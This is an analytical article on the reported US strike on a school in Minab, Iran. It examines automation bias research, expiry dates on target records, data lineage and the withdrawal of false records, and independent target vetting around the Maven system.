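In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the impact to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives, ABC Color reports. But on 14 July President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. In September UN investigators found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to consider it a war crime. They concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had said in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

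Officials say the internal report has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but this would have little effect while the Pentagon describes the report as unfinished.

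The Pentagon had still not released its conclusions by 27 November, according to ABC Color. That week a Tehran court held the first hearing in a civil case in which relatives of the dead are claiming compensation from the United States.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output and search less carefully for other evidence. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. Staff who assumed a target file was sound because Maven gave no warning would have made an error of omission.

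Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task and gave half the students a computer aid that was usually right. The gauges were always correct, and all the students could see them. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

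The comparison with an unaided group shows that the aid caused the missed events. But the participants were students, who have less at stake than officers and much less training. In later experiments, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy, but that working in pairs did not help much. Requiring a second officer to sign off may therefore add less protection than expected when both officers see the same display.

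Experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast images with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
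|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

An imagery analyst who sees a picture labelled "naval facility" has a rather similar task. But the size of the effect varies greatly between tasks. *Automation Bias* (2012), a review of medical research by Kate Goddard and colleagues, found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% on average.

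In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off with greater knowledge. A short introductory course could therefore make some users more trusting than before.

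These experiments make the officials' account of Minab credible but do not prove it. If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that records were old and deliberately accepted the risk, a choice that training against automation bias would not correct. Both accounts could be true of different people, since the staff who relied on Maven may not have been the commanders who disregarded the alerts.

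The value of a machine's silence depends on what it checks. Suppose 10% of old target records are wrong, and a program flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The chance that an unflagged record is wrong is then

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.3%

If the program does not check for stale data, the chance remains 10%. The display can look the same in both cases, unless it shows which checks the program ran and when.

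### Record age and expiry

An expiry date makes the age of a record part of the decision. If 1% of sites of some type change their use each year, the share of records that are wrong t years after the last check is

1 − 0.99ᵗ

After one year this is 1% of records, and after ten years it is about 9.6%. The real rate for Iranian military sites is unknown and would differ between a runway and an office building. Designers can set a shorter limit for sites that change often or where an error would endanger many civilians.

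The date on a record must refer to the last observation of the site, not the last edit. Otherwise, correcting a spelling mistake in 2025 makes the record look recent even if nobody has examined the building since 2013. Confirming an entry by rereading it should not update the date either. Each fact needs its own date, because somebody may have measured the coordinates last month but classified the building ten years ago.

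In the Minab case, there were warnings about the age of records, but commanders apparently bypassed them. A stricter system would keep an expired record off the strike list until someone checked the site or a named commander accepted the risk in writing. But this could also keep a real threat off the list in an emergency. If most records have expired, as CNN's account suggests for the opening targets, a commander may approve hundreds of exceptions at once. The software could then rank expired records by the likely harm of a mistake, so that analysts check a building with a new wall and public entrances before an isolated radar.

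### Lineage and withdrawal

Correcting a record in the database does not correct copies made from it earlier. By the time an analyst removes a military label from a school, the label may already be in a target list, a strike plan and a one-page brief. Data lineage, a part of provenance, records which items were made from which others. PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes these links in terms of data items, the activities that produced them and the people or programs responsible.

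When someone withdraws a false record, software can follow the links forwards and find everything derived from it. But it should not delete all of it, because some conclusions have other support. Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen set out a method for tracking this in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). They write the support for a conclusion as a sum of products. A product means that the conclusion needs all the items in it, and a sum means that any one of the terms is enough. Suppose the support for a hostile site is

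r·c + i·s

where r is an old database record, c is its coordinates, i is a fresh image and s is an intercepted signal. Withdrawing r sets it to zero, but i·s remains, so the conclusion still stands. If the support is only r·c, nothing remains and the software must withdraw the target.

This works only if i is independent. If an analyst labelled the fresh image by consulting the old record, the second term also contains r and becomes zero.

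Numerical estimates need a different calculation. If a position is the average of 100, 102 and 130 metres, it is about 110.7 metres. Removing the third report gives

(3 × 110.67 − 130) / 2 = 101 metres

A moving track is harder to repair because a false report also affects which later reports fall inside the gate. The software has to go back to the last estimate before the false report and reprocess the stored reports, including those it rejected.

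Withdrawing a false record does not remove it from printed briefs or officers' memories, so the system also needs to list who received each product and notify them. A false record is also hard to remove from a language model that has trained on it. An insider could misuse withdrawal by declaring a true record false, which could remove every warning that depends on it, so withdrawals need the same logs and second approval as other edits.

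### Independent target vetting

Target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. US doctrine makes it optional, according to The Decoder, but a former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign was unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether it requested formal vetting. Newser reports that a site flagged as a school should have come off the target list, and that US procedures call for a new check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

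Adding reviewers adds little protection if they all use the same record. According to The New Indian Express, the Minab target passed reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in its military status remained high throughout. If five reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of noticing the error, all five would miss it only about 1% of the time, but five reviewers who all accept the database's label are no more likely to catch the error than one.

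The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 had exposed the same weakness. That July, CIA Director George Tenet told a congressional committee that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement office. It located the office by a faulty method, and the databases used to check the target did not contain the embassy's current address. An intelligence officer doubted the location and tried to say so, but the strike went ahead and killed three people.

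A better review would give an imagery analyst the coordinates and a recent image, without the target's name or label, and ask what is there. At Minab, the analyst might have answered "school" or at least "walled building with a sports field". A second analyst could search maps, business listings and local websites. The Decoder reports that the school had been online for years and that some targeting experts favour automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. A civilian listing should lead to a human review instead of automatically taking the site off the target list, because an adversary who knew the rule could list a barracks as a school.

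Palantir has since added a Maven feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. It could find a note like the one from 2019 only if it had access to the system where the analyst wrote it.

Independent checks may take less time than the pace of the campaign suggests. At half an hour per target, a blind review of 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or two 12-hour shifts for 21 analysts. Difficult sites would take longer, and some sites might have no recent images. Finding qualified people could be the harder problem. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could already barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. He still saw no excuse for a command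 failing to verify its intelligence.
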